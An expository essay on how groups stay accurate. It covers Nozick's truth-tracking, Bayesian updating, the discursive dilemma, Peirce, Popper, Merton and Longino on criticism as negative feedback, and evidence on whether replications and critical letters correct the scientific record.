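# Epistemic norms that keep a group accurate: criticism, free inquiry and the rules of argument

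## What it means for a group to track the truth

Epistemic norms are the rules, mostly unwritten, for how people in a group form and challenge beliefs ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). Scientific fields, juries, newsrooms and online forums all have them. Philosophers study them within social epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge about how people come to know things together. They usually trace it to John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper. All three treated criticism between people as central to knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002). The subject matters in practice because some groups find and fix their mistakes, while others defend them for years.

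The political philosopher Christian List points out in *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005) that a random crowd in London's Leicester Square has no beliefs of its own. A court or an expert panel can be said to have beliefs because it has a procedure for reaching a position and announcing it. For a looser body such as a scientific field, the nearest equivalent to a group belief is the view that most members accept.

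### Nozick's two conditions

People can believe something true by luck. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridgement of work from 1981, asked what a true belief needs before it amounts to knowledge, and proposed two conditions:

- If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
- If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets both, in Nozick's phrase, "tracks the truth".

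A true belief based on good evidence can still fail the requirement about falsehood. For example, you might have good evidence that a colleague in your office owns a Ford, and so believe that somebody in the office owns one. The colleague has sold the car, but a stranger sitting there happens to own a Ford. Your belief is true, but you would still have held it if the stranger had not owned one.

The requirement about truth asks for more than a true belief, because Nozick meant it to cover slightly different situations in which the claim still holds. In an example he took from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, a dictator dies, and the newspapers report the death and then falsely deny it. Everyone who sees the denial either believes it or no longer knows what to think. One person happens to miss it and goes on believing the truth. Nozick declines to call this belief knowledge, because the person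 would have dropped it on reading a later edition.

Both failures carry over to groups. Imagine a hospital committee that must judge whether a new blood thinner prevents more strokes than the drug already on the wards. Suppose the committee correctly concludes that it does. If the members got there by reading the trials, including the unfavorable ones, they would probably have rejected a worse drug. If they got there because the chair has admired the manufacturer for years and nobody contradicts the chair, the conclusion is still true, but they would have endorsed a useless drug too. Or suppose that the members did read the trials, but a journal then withdrew the main one in error and the notice went to a disused mailbox. The committee still believes the truth, but it would have abandoned that belief if it had seen the notice.

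The comparison has to keep the method of forming the belief fixed. A grandmother who sees her grandson up and about knows that he is well, even if her family would have lied had he been ill, because looking at him would have shown her the illness. A committee's method is its procedure: whom it hears, what it reads, and how it votes.

List turned Nozick's conditions into two probabilities that one can estimate for any such procedure, which makes tracking a matter of degree. A group's positive reliability on a claim is the probability that it believes the claim, given that the claim is true. Its negative reliability is the probability that it does not believe the claim, given that the claim is false. A committee that endorses every drug has a positive reliability of 1 and a negative reliability of 0.

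### Bayes' theorem

These two probabilities settle how much an outsider should learn from the committee's verdict. The calculation is Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In words: take the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, multiply it by the probability the hypothesis had beforehand, and divide by the overall probability of the evidence. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

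P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

where P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H).

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior probability and P(H | E) the posterior.

In a made-up example, 20 of every 100 new drugs that reach the committee are better than the old treatment. The committee has a positive reliability of 0.8 and a negative reliability of 0.9, so it endorses 16 of the 20 better drugs and 8 of the 80 others. Of its 24 endorsements, 16 are correct, so an endorsement raises the probability that a drug is better from 20% to about 67%. The committee that endorses everything approves all 100 drugs, 20 of which are better, so its approval leaves the probability at 20%.

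The same rule is shorter in terms of odds. Posterior odds equal prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is P(E | H) divided by P(E | not-H). For the careful committee, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so prior odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1. For the committee that approves everything, the ratio is 1, so its approval leaves the odds unchanged, however confidently people present it.

### Careful members, inaccurate group

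Appointing better reasoners is not enough to make a group more reliable. Suppose a drug is suitable only if it works and is safe, and three members vote as follows.

| | Does it work? | Is it safe? | Is it suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group can hold inconsistent views even when each member is consistent. For example, a majority may hold that a drug works, a majority that it is safe, and a majority that it is unsuitable, even if everyone agrees that a safe drug that works is suitable. Theorists call this the discursive dilemma. List, who illustrates it with experts disagreeing about air pollution, also reports a proof that the problem extends beyond majority voting to any procedure that accepts all consistent combinations of opinion, weighs members equally and treats every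 question alike.

Accuracy can suffer as badly as consistency. By the Condorcet jury theorem, if each member of a group is right more often than wrong on a single question, and their errors are independent, the majority's reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. But suppose the drug is both effective and safe, and each doctor has a 60% chance of judging each point correctly. On average, only 36% of doctors (0.6 × 0.6) will then find it suitable. If 101 such doctors vote on suitability alone, the chance of a majority in favour is below 1%. If the same doctors, with the same opinions, vote on effectiveness and safety separately and combine the results, the chance that they approve the drug is about 96%. A large group that votes only on suitability will reject nearly every drug, good or bad, so it can be right to reject a bad drug without tracking the truth.

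When a group votes on the parts of a question, whoever chooses the parts can steer the outcome. The arithmetic also depends on errors being independent, and doctors who trained together and read the same trials may make the same mistakes.

Communication can also lead a group of sensible people astray. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled a scientific community as a network of researchers who share results. Networks in which everyone heard from everyone sometimes settled permanently on the wrong theory. Sparse networks took longer to agree but made this mistake less often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the effect nearly vanishes when the modellers add more researchers or widen the gap between the rival theories, so the model is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does. *The Independence Thesis* (2011), by Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, gives firmer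 support for the general point. It proves, for four criteria of rationality, that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. A familiar example of the second, less obvious case is the stubborn scientist who keeps working on an unpopular theory until the evidence for it arrives.

### Peirce's four ways of settling opinion

Much therefore depends on how a community settles its opinions, the subject of *The Fixation of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce described doubt as an irritation and inquiry as the struggle to get rid of it. In his account, any firm belief ends the struggle, whether or not it is true. He compared four ways of reaching a firm belief.

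The method of tenacity is to pick an answer, repeat it and avoid whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it shook his belief in free trade. Peirce thought the method could not last, because anyone who follows it will meet people who disagree with him, and in some saner moment it will occur to him that their opinions may be as good as his own.

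Under the method of authority, an institution makes everyone cling to the same beliefs. It teaches an approved doctrine, punishes people who hold others and keeps everyone ignorant of reasons to change their minds. Peirce rated this method far above tenacity and credited it with faiths that had lasted for ages. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and a few individuals will always notice that people in other countries and centuries believed otherwise. They see that they hold their own creed only because of how they happened to be raised, and they begin to doubt it.

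The a priori method drops the coercion. People talk freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason", as Plato did when he matched the distances between the heavenly spheres to the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Peirce respected this method more than the use of force, but thought its failure was the most obvious. It makes inquiry something like taste, which follows fashion, and that is why metaphysicians had swung back and forth between material and spiritual systems without agreeing.

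The remaining method is scientific investigation, in which something outside human opinion settles what people believe. Peirce assumed that real things exist independently of what anyone thinks of them and act on everyone's senses according to regular laws. Investigators who start with very different views should then reach the same conclusion if they keep investigating.

Peirce argued that science alone can correct its own mistakes. Someone who practises tenacity, clinging to the beliefs he already has, cannot do it wrongly, because the method requires whatever he finds necessary to shut out doubt. A state that suppresses heresy is the only judge of whether it is doing so properly. But an investigator can follow rules that further investigation would show to be wrong, and discovering this is part of the same method. Peirce did not use the word "self-correcting" in the essay, but his editors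 Houser and Kloesel later wrote of his stress on the "self-corrective nature" of science. In Nozick's terms, a belief that rests on stubbornness, decree or fashion would stay the same if the facts were different.

Two difficulties remain. Peirce admitted that investigation cannot prove his assumption about real things, and claimed only that practising the method never gives anyone cause to doubt it. The second is that working scientists take a great deal on authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they repeat only some experiments and accept many results on trust, and in large physics collaborations no single participant fully understands the evidence. This need not ruin Peirce's contrast, because trust is compatible with tracking the truth as long as somebody can check the result and the people relying on it would hear if it failed. Whether they would hear depends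 on the community's norms.

### What an epistemic norm is

In *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms* (2014), the philosopher Peter Graham uses Philip Pettit's three-part test for social norms. A practice is a social norm if most members of the group follow it, they approve of following it and disapprove of failing to, and this approval and disapproval help keep them following it. Eating breakfast, though common, fails the test because disapproval doesn't sustain it, and exercise fails because many people recommend it but don't do it. Graham argues that "Provide true and relevant information" meets all three conditions and brings other duties with it, because informing others reliably requires looking for evidence and believing in proportion to it.

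An epistemic norm is a shared expectation about how members should form, state, challenge or revise beliefs, backed by some reaction when a member breaks it. Philosophers disagree about which reactions count. Antti Kauppinen, in *Epistemic Norms and Epistemic Accountability*, holds that the distinctive one is a loss of trust. In his example, Speculative Sam announces in a pub that Russia is about to attack Ukraine, with no more evidence than anyone else at the table. Sam sincerely believes it and nothing depends on the remark, so resentment would be out of place. His listeners simply give less weight to what he says next. On this view, people who shame or ostracise a careless speaker are enforcing a moral or social rule, even if the offence was a bad argument. The broader definition suits the study of real groups, which use all these reactions, but Kauppinen's distinction is worth remembering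 when a penalty looks out of proportion to a mistake.

People can sometimes gain by breaking the rules of inquiry. A committee member who owns shares in a manufacturer, for example, might profit from hiding a trial that is unfavorable to its product. In *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, Hannon and Woodard argue that private gain does not excuse such a breach, because the rules serve goals that people hold collectively.

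The definition covers bad norms as well as good ones. "Junior doctors do not contradict the chair" is an epistemic norm, and a committee that enforces it will track the chair's opinions rather than the truth. Sorting norms by what they govern helps show which ones make a group more accurate.

On the hospital committee, norms about who may speak determine whether a pharmacist or a ward nurse can raise an objection, and at which meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four norms that the philosopher Helen Longino proposes for scientific communities, including recognised venues for criticism and "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. Under tempered equality, everyone starts with the standing to speak but can lose it by refusing to engage with criticism.

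Members of a group need some common view of what counts as a reason. If a committee is assessing a drug, for example, its members need some common view of whether it bears on the drug that the manufacturer paid for the main trial, or that patients might panic if the committee reports a side effect. Longino's corresponding norm is that the standards of discussion should be public. Argumentation theorists have a long catalogue of fallacies, which are arguments that seem better than they are.

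Someone has to answer each objection, and if it is sound, the committee has to change its view. Longino calls this uptake, meaning that a community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism. A committee without uptake could let the nurse speak, agree that her evidence was relevant, thank her and prescribe the drug as before. An error can set off its own correction, which engineers call negative feedback, only if someone has to respond to objections.

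## Criticism as negative feedback

A thermostat is the textbook example of negative feedback. If it is set to 20°C, a switch turns the heater on when the thermometer reads 19 and off when the reading passes 20. The heater changes the temperature and the temperature controls the heater, so engineers call this a closed loop. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it runs for the same number of hours in January and in May, even if the room is freezing.

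Every part of the loop has to work. If the thermometer sticks at 20, the wire to the heater breaks, or the fuel runs out, the room goes cold. The response also has to be the right size and come at the right time. With a powerful heater and a slow thermometer, the temperature swings back and forth, because the room gets too hot before the switch turns the heater off and too cold before the switch turns it on again.

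Criticism can correct errors in a group's beliefs, much as a heater corrects the temperature of a cold room. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, but no instrument measures how far a group's beliefs are from the truth. People have to compare the beliefs with the evidence, and other people have to act on the results.

### One error, four steps

Suppose the hospital committee approves the new blood thinner and issues a dosing table that lists twice the correct dose for patients with weak kidneys.

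Somebody has to detect the error. A pharmacist notices that three of these patients have bled in one month and compares the table with the trial reports. If she had more wards to cover, she might not have checked.

She then has to voice it. She might instead correct the dose for her own patients and say nothing, especially if the chair wrote the table and remembers who contradicts him.

The committee has to hear the pharmacist. Her message might go unread, or the doctors might dismiss it because a pharmacist does not treat patients.

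Finally, the members have to revise the table and replace the copies on the wards.

All four steps worked in a case that Dutilh Novaes and Dede (2025) describe in *Critical Contextual Empiricism for Busy People*. In the early 1990s the mathematician Andrew Wiles produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 350 years. Reviewers found a serious mistake in the first complete version, and Wiles spent a year repairing it. This kind of correction is easier in mathematics than in medicine. The reviewers' job was to look for mistakes, and they and Wiles agreed on what a valid proof is.

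### A model of the loop

A made-up model shows how the steps combine. Suppose a group makes d new errors each year and corrects a fraction g of those it already holds. If E is this year's stock of errors, then

E next year = (1 − g) × E + d

The stock of errors stops changing when the group corrects as many as it makes (g × E = d), so it settles at d ÷ g.

An error disappears only if all four steps happen, so g is the product of their probabilities. Suppose that in any year there is a 0.5 chance that somebody detects a given error, a 0.5 chance that this person speaks up, a 0.4 chance that the others listen and a 0.5 chance that they then revise the belief. Each probability is at least 0.4, but g is only 0.05. If the group makes 10 new errors a year, the stock of errors settles at 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200, and the average error survives for 20 years.

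If everyone who notices an error speaks up, the probability of that step doubles from 0.5 to 1. Then g doubles to 0.1 and the stock of errors eventually settles at 100. The stock falls only from 200 to 190 in the first year, and takes almost seven years to get halfway to its new level. If any of the four probabilities is zero, g is also zero, and the group accumulates 10 errors a year without limit, whatever the other three are.

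This arithmetic overstates the benefit of criticism because it assumes that every objection is sound. If the new outspokenness also talked the group out of 10 true beliefs a year, d would rise to 20 and the stock would go back to 200. Errors can also cause other errors, as when surgeons build a protocol on the faulty dosing table. If each standing error produced 0.03 new ones a year, the net rate of removal would drop from 0.05 to 0.02, and the stock would settle at 500. If each produced 0.05 or more, the stock would never settle. The probabilities also don't stay fixed in real groups. People find the easy errors early, leaving the hard ones, an objection dismissed once gets less of a hearing the next time, and some beliefs come with a built-in reason to distrust anyone who doubts them.

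### Popper on conjecture and refutation

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, built his theory of knowledge around removing error. In his 1957 lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, he traced this work back to the autumn of 1919, when he began to ask what makes a theory scientific.

In Popper's account, a theory starts as a conjecture, a guess at the answer to a problem. No number of confirming observations can prove it, but scientists can test it by trying hard to make its predictions fail. If a theory implies a prediction that turns out to be false, the theory is false too, by the rule logicians call modus tollens. If the prediction is true, the theory may still be false, because false theories also have some true consequences. For example, a thousand patients who take a certain dose without bleeding don't prove that nobody bleeds on it, but one patient who bleeds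 disproves it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this logical relation between statements from a practical sense of falsification, also found in Popper's work, in which scientists try to expose the failings of one another's theories. Falsification in this practical sense is a social activity, and it describes the feedback loop. Popper thought criticism works by eliminating false theories, while Mill expected it to improve theories as well.

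Popper also explained why the critic should be someone other than the author. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), in a passage the blog idiolect reproduces in *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he argued that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" rather than from individual scientists trying to be objective. A scientist may be fully convinced that a theory is unassailable, and competitors will take that as a challenge. On this view, the chair who wrote the dosing table does not need to doubt it, as long as other people want to find fault with it and are free to do so, and the committee can change it without the chair's approval.

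This account has two gaps. First, a failed prediction seldom identifies what was wrong. The patients may have bled because of another medicine or a laboratory mix-up, and a defender of the table can always suggest an explanation like these. According to the Encyclopedia, logical falsificationism is no longer plausible as a description of how scientists work. Second, rivalry alone does not make people argue fairly. Competitors could attack a theory by spreading rumours or pointing to its author's nationality.

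### Merton's four norms

The American sociologist Robert Merton thought that scientists generally argue fairly because they hold one another to a shared code. *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) describes the four norms he found in it. Nobody had written the code down, so he inferred it from scientists' customs, their writings about the scientific spirit and their indignation when a colleague broke a rule.

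Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, whatever the race, nationality, religion or class of the person who makes it. Merton remarked that a Nuremberg decree could not invalidate the Haber process, a method of making ammonia named after a German chemist of Jewish descent. The norm also applies to careers. When the Royal Society was reluctant to admit John Graunt, a tradesman who had done pioneering work on population statistics, Charles II told its fellows to admit any more such tradesmen they could find.

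Merton used "communism", which later writers usually call communalism, to mean that findings belong to everybody. The discoverer gets only recognition, and has to publish to get it. Henry Cavendish drew admiration, but also some disapproval for keeping important discoveries to himself.

Merton's norm of disinterestedness relies on scrutiny by other experts, not on pure motives. He accepted that scientists may want fame and that competition tempts them to cheat, but honesty is in their interest because other experts can check their results. He believed that this "rigorous policing" explained why fraud was almost absent from science. That part of the essay has aged badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim to have linked a childhood vaccine to autism, which took 12 years to debunk. It adds that fear for one's reputation deters cheating only if detection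 is likely.

The norm closest to negative feedback is organised scepticism, which Merton called a mandate of both method and institution. As a rule of method, it requires scientists to suspend judgement temporarily and examine beliefs by the standards of evidence and logic. A person could do this alone, but the institution makes it a routine that does not depend on anyone's temperament. Peer review is the clearest case, and Dutilh Novaes and Dede treat it as the embodiment of Merton's norm. A journal asks other experts to assess each serious submission before publication, even if it looks good, so a critical report is not an accusation.

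Organised scepticism also extends to subjects that other institutions protect. Most societies separate the sacred, which people are expected to respect uncritically, from things they may analyse freely, and Merton observed that scientists ignore this boundary. This brings them into conflict with churches and, more often by the 1940s, with political and economic groups. The opponents need not object to any particular discovery. Merton thought that many of them vaguely feared that scepticism threatened the existing distribution of power. He wrote that central control of institutions in totalitarian states narrowed the room for science.

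Each norm supports part of the feedback loop. When scientists publish everything, outsiders can detect errors. When scepticism is routine, scientists treat objections as ordinary work instead of insults. Universalism means that they consider a sound objection whoever makes it, and accountability to peers puts pressure on authors who refuse to revise.

In *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* (2020), Catarina Dutilh Novaes notes that Merton proposed these norms as ideals, and that critics have attacked them both as a description of science and as a model for it. Merton knew that scientists broke the norms. In 1914, after 93 German scientists and scholars signed a patriotic manifesto, researchers on both sides of the war accused enemy scientists of bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Merton argued that the quarrel confirmed universalism, since an accusation of national bias makes sense only among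 people who think science should be free of it. But people can recognise a norm and still break it when it conflicts with their loyalties.

### Longino's four conditions

Even a community that follows Merton's norms can miss an error if all its members take the same thing for granted. Longino built an account of scientific knowledge around this problem. Her *How Values Can Be Good for Science* starts from the gap between data and hypotheses. Suppose that a hormone and a behaviour regularly occur together. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate such processes and are not by-products of them. Scientists usually leave these assumptions unstated, and social values can enter a theory through them. Criticism should expose them, which the people who hold them find hard to do.

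In *The Third Way*, a review of Longino's work, Philip Kitcher (2002) gives an example. Before the 1970s, studies of dominance among primates focused on aggression between males. When women entered the field in large numbers, they noticed different events and showed that apparently subordinate males could reproduce very successfully by making friends with females.

Longino holds that a community's results are objective to the degree that the community meets her four conditions on criticism. Removing the conditions one at a time shows which step of the feedback loop each supports.

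Critics need recognised venues to voice what they have detected. Dutilh Novaes and Dede explain that Longino wants criticism to appear in the same journals and conferences as original research and to earn the same respect. She concedes that limited space, commercial secrecy and the habit of equating research with positive results all marginalise it. Published criticism may still not find an audience. In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) found no sign that a published critical letter changes how often scientists cite the paper it criticises.

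Critics have a claim to a hearing only when the group's standards are public. For Longino, these standards include a community's research goals, background assumptions, rules of method and ethical guidelines. They let the pharmacist hold the committee to something it already accepts, for instance by showing that the dosing table contradicts the committee's own main trial. If the standards are secret or shift from one meeting to the next, the doctors can dismiss any objection as irrelevant. Members can criticise the standards too, and should drop those that no longer serve the community's aims.

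Tempered equality matters most for detecting errors, because a community that excludes people, or admits them but doesn't listen, loses whatever they would have noticed. Longino wrote in 1990 that qualified practitioners must share intellectual authority equally (quoted by Steel and colleagues in *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*). The word "tempered" came later and allows for differences in expertise.

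The feedback loop fails at its last step without uptake, which means taking criticism into account. Members can meet Longino's uptake condition without giving up the criticized belief, by modifying it, collecting new data or finding better arguments for it. In a passage that Hicks quotes in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Longino says that critics must also take account of the replies to their objections.

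A community can satisfy all four conditions and still keep the errors that every member shares. Longino accepts this, and adds that shared assumptions may even grow stronger because they appear to have survived criticism. In the model, the probability of detecting these shared errors is zero. Longino's remedy is to invite criticism from other communities, but a community with the necessary perspective may be far away or not yet exist. She therefore regards all background assumptions as provisional.

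### Objections and replies

Longino writes that a community must not treat any claim as immune to criticism, which raises the question of whether it must keep answering objections it has already refuted. Dutilh Novaes and Dede report that the philosopher Justin Biddle finds her account too demanding. He argues that scientists commit themselves to particular aims and techniques, and that a researcher who had to stay open to everything would spend the day answering critics. Biddle would prefer a community to divide its members among several lines of research and let each group pursue its own doggedly.

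Defenders can reply that the duty to respond is smaller than it looks. Critics who ignore the answers they have received break the same rule, a point Longino uses against creationists. The duty also need not fall on each scientist. Rolin (2021) classes Longino's conditions as norms for communities, not rules for which individual scientists are accountable, so one good published reply can serve for everybody. And on Longino's account, if a critic shows only that an assumption lacks firm support, the community has to hold it less confidently but need not abandon it unless it conflicts with accepted data or the community's other commitments. So the committee may refer the pharmacist to its earlier answer if she only repeats a refuted complaint, but it has to look again if she brings new cases of bleeding.

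The harder problem is to decide when somebody has answered an objection. Hicks discusses hereditarianism, the attempt to explain racial inequalities by innate biological differences. Its opponents say that hereditarians have ignored decisive criticisms. Hereditarians say that a taboo keeps their work out of mainstream journals and that their opponents have failed to respond. Hicks thinks the claim of a taboo is false, but expects hereditarians to dispute the methods behind any finding that it is false, and settling the dispute would take a great deal of time and specialist knowledge.

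Hicks had raised the difficulty in 2011. Longino tells communities to cultivate dissent, which seems to oblige them to cultivate racist scientists. Several of her defenders, including Kirstin Borgerson and Rolin, answer that such scientists fail the condition of uptake. Rolin adds that racist ideologies violate tempered equality, because they deny people intellectual authority on the grounds of identity. Hicks now thinks the appeal to uptake misses the point, because the reason to exclude Nazis is moral and holds however well they respond to criticism. That may be right, but it is a separate question from accuracy. The more modest lesson for a group that wants to be accurate is that members who dismiss an objection as old should be able to produce the earlier answer, so that anyone can check whether it was good.

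Criticism also takes time. Dutilh Novaes and Dede cite an estimate that scientists spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020, for little reward. Busy people decide whom to take seriously before they read the arguments. They notice only some critics, and among those they favour the trustworthy and the prestigious. Dutilh Novaes and Dede conclude that every large community needs filters, and that Longino's account should make room for them. Limited attention complicates the advice to encourage more criticism. If twice as many people speak up and each is half as likely to get a hearing, g remains at 0.05 and the group holds as many errors as before.

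The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that critical discussion helps at all. She argues that it often entrenches people in their positions, and that peer pressure and deference to authority suppress useful evidence. She prefers dissent without deliberation, and objects that Longino offers no historical cases to show that the conditions work, even approximately. Wray (1999) answers Solomon and others in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, and credits Longino with seeing that social influences do not all harm inquiry. Longino's requirement of tempered equality is also supposed to prevent the pressure and deference that Solomon describes. This is a fair reply, but it is too easy if it excuses every failure by saying that the community did not meet the conditions. Its defenders need examples of communities that came close to meeting them and made fewer mistakes as a result.

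Kitcher admires much of Longino's account, but he thinks tempered equality is little more than a sketch and mixes up two problems. The Millian problem arises when a community excludes the people who would have thought of the correct hypothesis, as in primatology. The solution is to bring people with relevantly different points of view into the research. The Interest problem arises when the accepted results are true but serve only some people, as when medical researchers neglect infectious diseases that mostly kill the poor. Solving it is up to the institutions that distribute the money. Only the Millian problem is about error, so a group can become more accurate by changing who does the research without changing who pays for it.

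Karyn Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity in Longino's sense amounts to agreement among people. If so, a community could meet every condition and still agree on something false. Freedman concludes that Longino's argument for diversity is ultimately political. Kitcher's reading of Longino suggests an answer. He takes her to hold that scientific theories and models must also conform to reality, much as a map must fit the terrain, although the map's purpose determines which features it has to get right. On that reading, a criticism is sound because of how things are, whether or not the community accepts it. The four conditions make sound criticism more likely to change what people believe, but they cannot supply the evidence critics need.

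## Whether criticism corrects the scientific record

Peirce argued that science can correct its own mistakes. To find out whether scientists do so in practice, researchers have repeated published studies to see how many hold up, and have tracked whether other scientists stop relying on the ones that don't.

### How many findings hold up

One of the largest attempts to repeat published work is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which DARPA, the American military research agency, funded. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018 and checked samples of them in three ways.

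| Check | What the researchers did | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Repeated the same analysis on the same data | 143 | 54% of papers matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Gave the same data to at least five analysts per paper, who each chose their own method | 100 | 74% of the new analyses led to the original conclusion |
| Replicability | Asked the same question of new data | 164 | 49% of papers replicated |

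*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from the 164 papers. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. A claim counted as replicated if the new data gave a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original. By convention, a result is significant if data that extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. Of the 274 claims, 151 (55%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and giving each paper equal weight lowers the figure to 49%. The median effect size fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

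The replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions of success the team tried. The lowest figure comes from counting a replication as successful only if the original estimate lies within its margin of error, so a replication can fail by finding a larger effect. The highest comes from pooling the old data with the new, which counts the original evidence a second time. The sample was also not fully random, because the programme picked papers at random but teams took on the ones they had the skills and money to repeat.

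The reproducibility results show how hard it is for an outsider to detect an error. The researchers could get the data for 24% of the 600 papers they assessed. When the original authors had shared both data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely, compared with 11% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public records. Many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing, so newer papers may do better.

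### What a failed replication means

This does not mean that half of these findings are false, because no replication copies the original exactly, and the difference may matter. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice rests on a theory of why the original worked, and if that theory is wrong, a true finding can fail to replicate.

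Published effects also tend to be too large, because journals favour significant results. In 200 of the SCORE papers, about 90% of the reported results were significant. Suppose a real effect is 2 units and each study measures it with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 to be significant, so about half of the studies find a significant effect, and their estimates average 2.8. A replicator who believes the 2.8 will choose a sample large enough to detect an effect of that size 90% of the time. The real effect is smaller, so the replication has only a 65% chance of detecting it. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) finds that replications detect effects less often than planned even when the original estimates are unbiased, because an overestimate lowers a replication's chance of detecting the effect more than an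 equal underestimate raises it.

SCORE largely avoided this problem because its replications were very sensitive. The median one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one, so a failure is strong evidence against an effect of that size but weaker evidence against a smaller one. By the standard formula, the same study would miss an effect half as large about 36% of the time. If there is no effect, it would fail to confirm the finding 97.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.975, or about 0.37. After a failed replication, someone who had thought a half-sized effect and no effect were equally likely should give the half-sized effect a probability of about 27%.

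A scientist who keeps citing a finding after one failed replication is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. But a fall from 50% to 27% is large, and in a community that responds to evidence it should have some effect on citations.

### Critical letters

A critical letter is a short article that a journal publishes to dispute a particular paper. Chen and colleagues collected more than 3,000 of them from Nature, Science, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) and the journals of the American Physical Society. Critics mostly targeted prominent work. In PNAS, the average target had more early citations than about two thirds of the journal's papers.

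The researchers paired each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal, field and period that had a similar number of citations. Over the next three years, the two sets of papers gained citations at the same rate in four of the five groups of journals. In the fifth group, the more specialised physics journals, the criticised papers gained slightly more. Scientists whose papers were criticised went on publishing as much as comparable colleagues, and their later work was cited as often.

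The team read a sample of the letters and found that most rested on substantial work, such as new data or a partial replication. The letters therefore probably got little response because few people saw them, not because they were weak. In the general journals, only about 10% of the papers that later cited a criticised article also cited the letter, and that share fell with time. The papers that cited both tended to be on closely related subjects. Scientists in more distant fields, who are least able to spot the flaw themselves, were the least likely to know about the criticism. So the feedback loop appears to have failed because too few scientists heard the criticism after it was published.

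### Failed replications

A failed replication should be harder to ignore than a letter. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) studied four cases from psychology in which a replication by many laboratories contradicted a much smaller original study. One concerned ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for the next task. The classic 1998 experiment tested 67 people and reported a very large effect. A 2016 replication by 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found almost no effect.

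Before the replication, 79% of the papers citing the 1998 experiment did so favourably. Afterwards 77% did, and only 18% of the papers citing the experiment in 2019 also cited the replication. Citations changed a little more for facial feedback, the claim that a person's expression affects their emotions. Favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of citing papers that also cited the replication rose from 13% to 41% over three years.

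Across the four cases, 60 papers cited the replication and still cited the original favourably. Of these, 31 explained why, usually by pointing to differences in method. That argument is reasonable for ego depletion, where the replicators used a modified, computer-based task. Longino would count such an explanation as uptake even if it turned out to be wrong. The other 29 papers gave no reason, and most papers citing the originals didn't mention the replication.

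Four cases chosen for their drama are weak evidence about ordinary failures. Several researchers have instead used the Reproducibility Project, which in 2015 reported attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies from 2008. According to *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026), 97% of the original studies reported significant effects, compared with 36% of the replications. von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 of the original articles. Those that failed to replicate lost 5 to 9% of their citations relative to those that replicated, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Under 3% of the papers citing an original also cited the attempt to replicate it. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, studied 95 of the replications and also found little sign that citations adjusted to the results.

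*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) added replications of economics papers and of social science experiments from Nature and Science, for a total of 80 papers. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, and the gap stayed about the same after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations acknowledged the failure. Experts who bet on the results beforehand had predicted well which studies would fail, and SCORE's forecasters were right about three quarters of the time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. They cannot test that explanation with their data, but the bets show that people doubted many of these papers before anyone repeated the studies.

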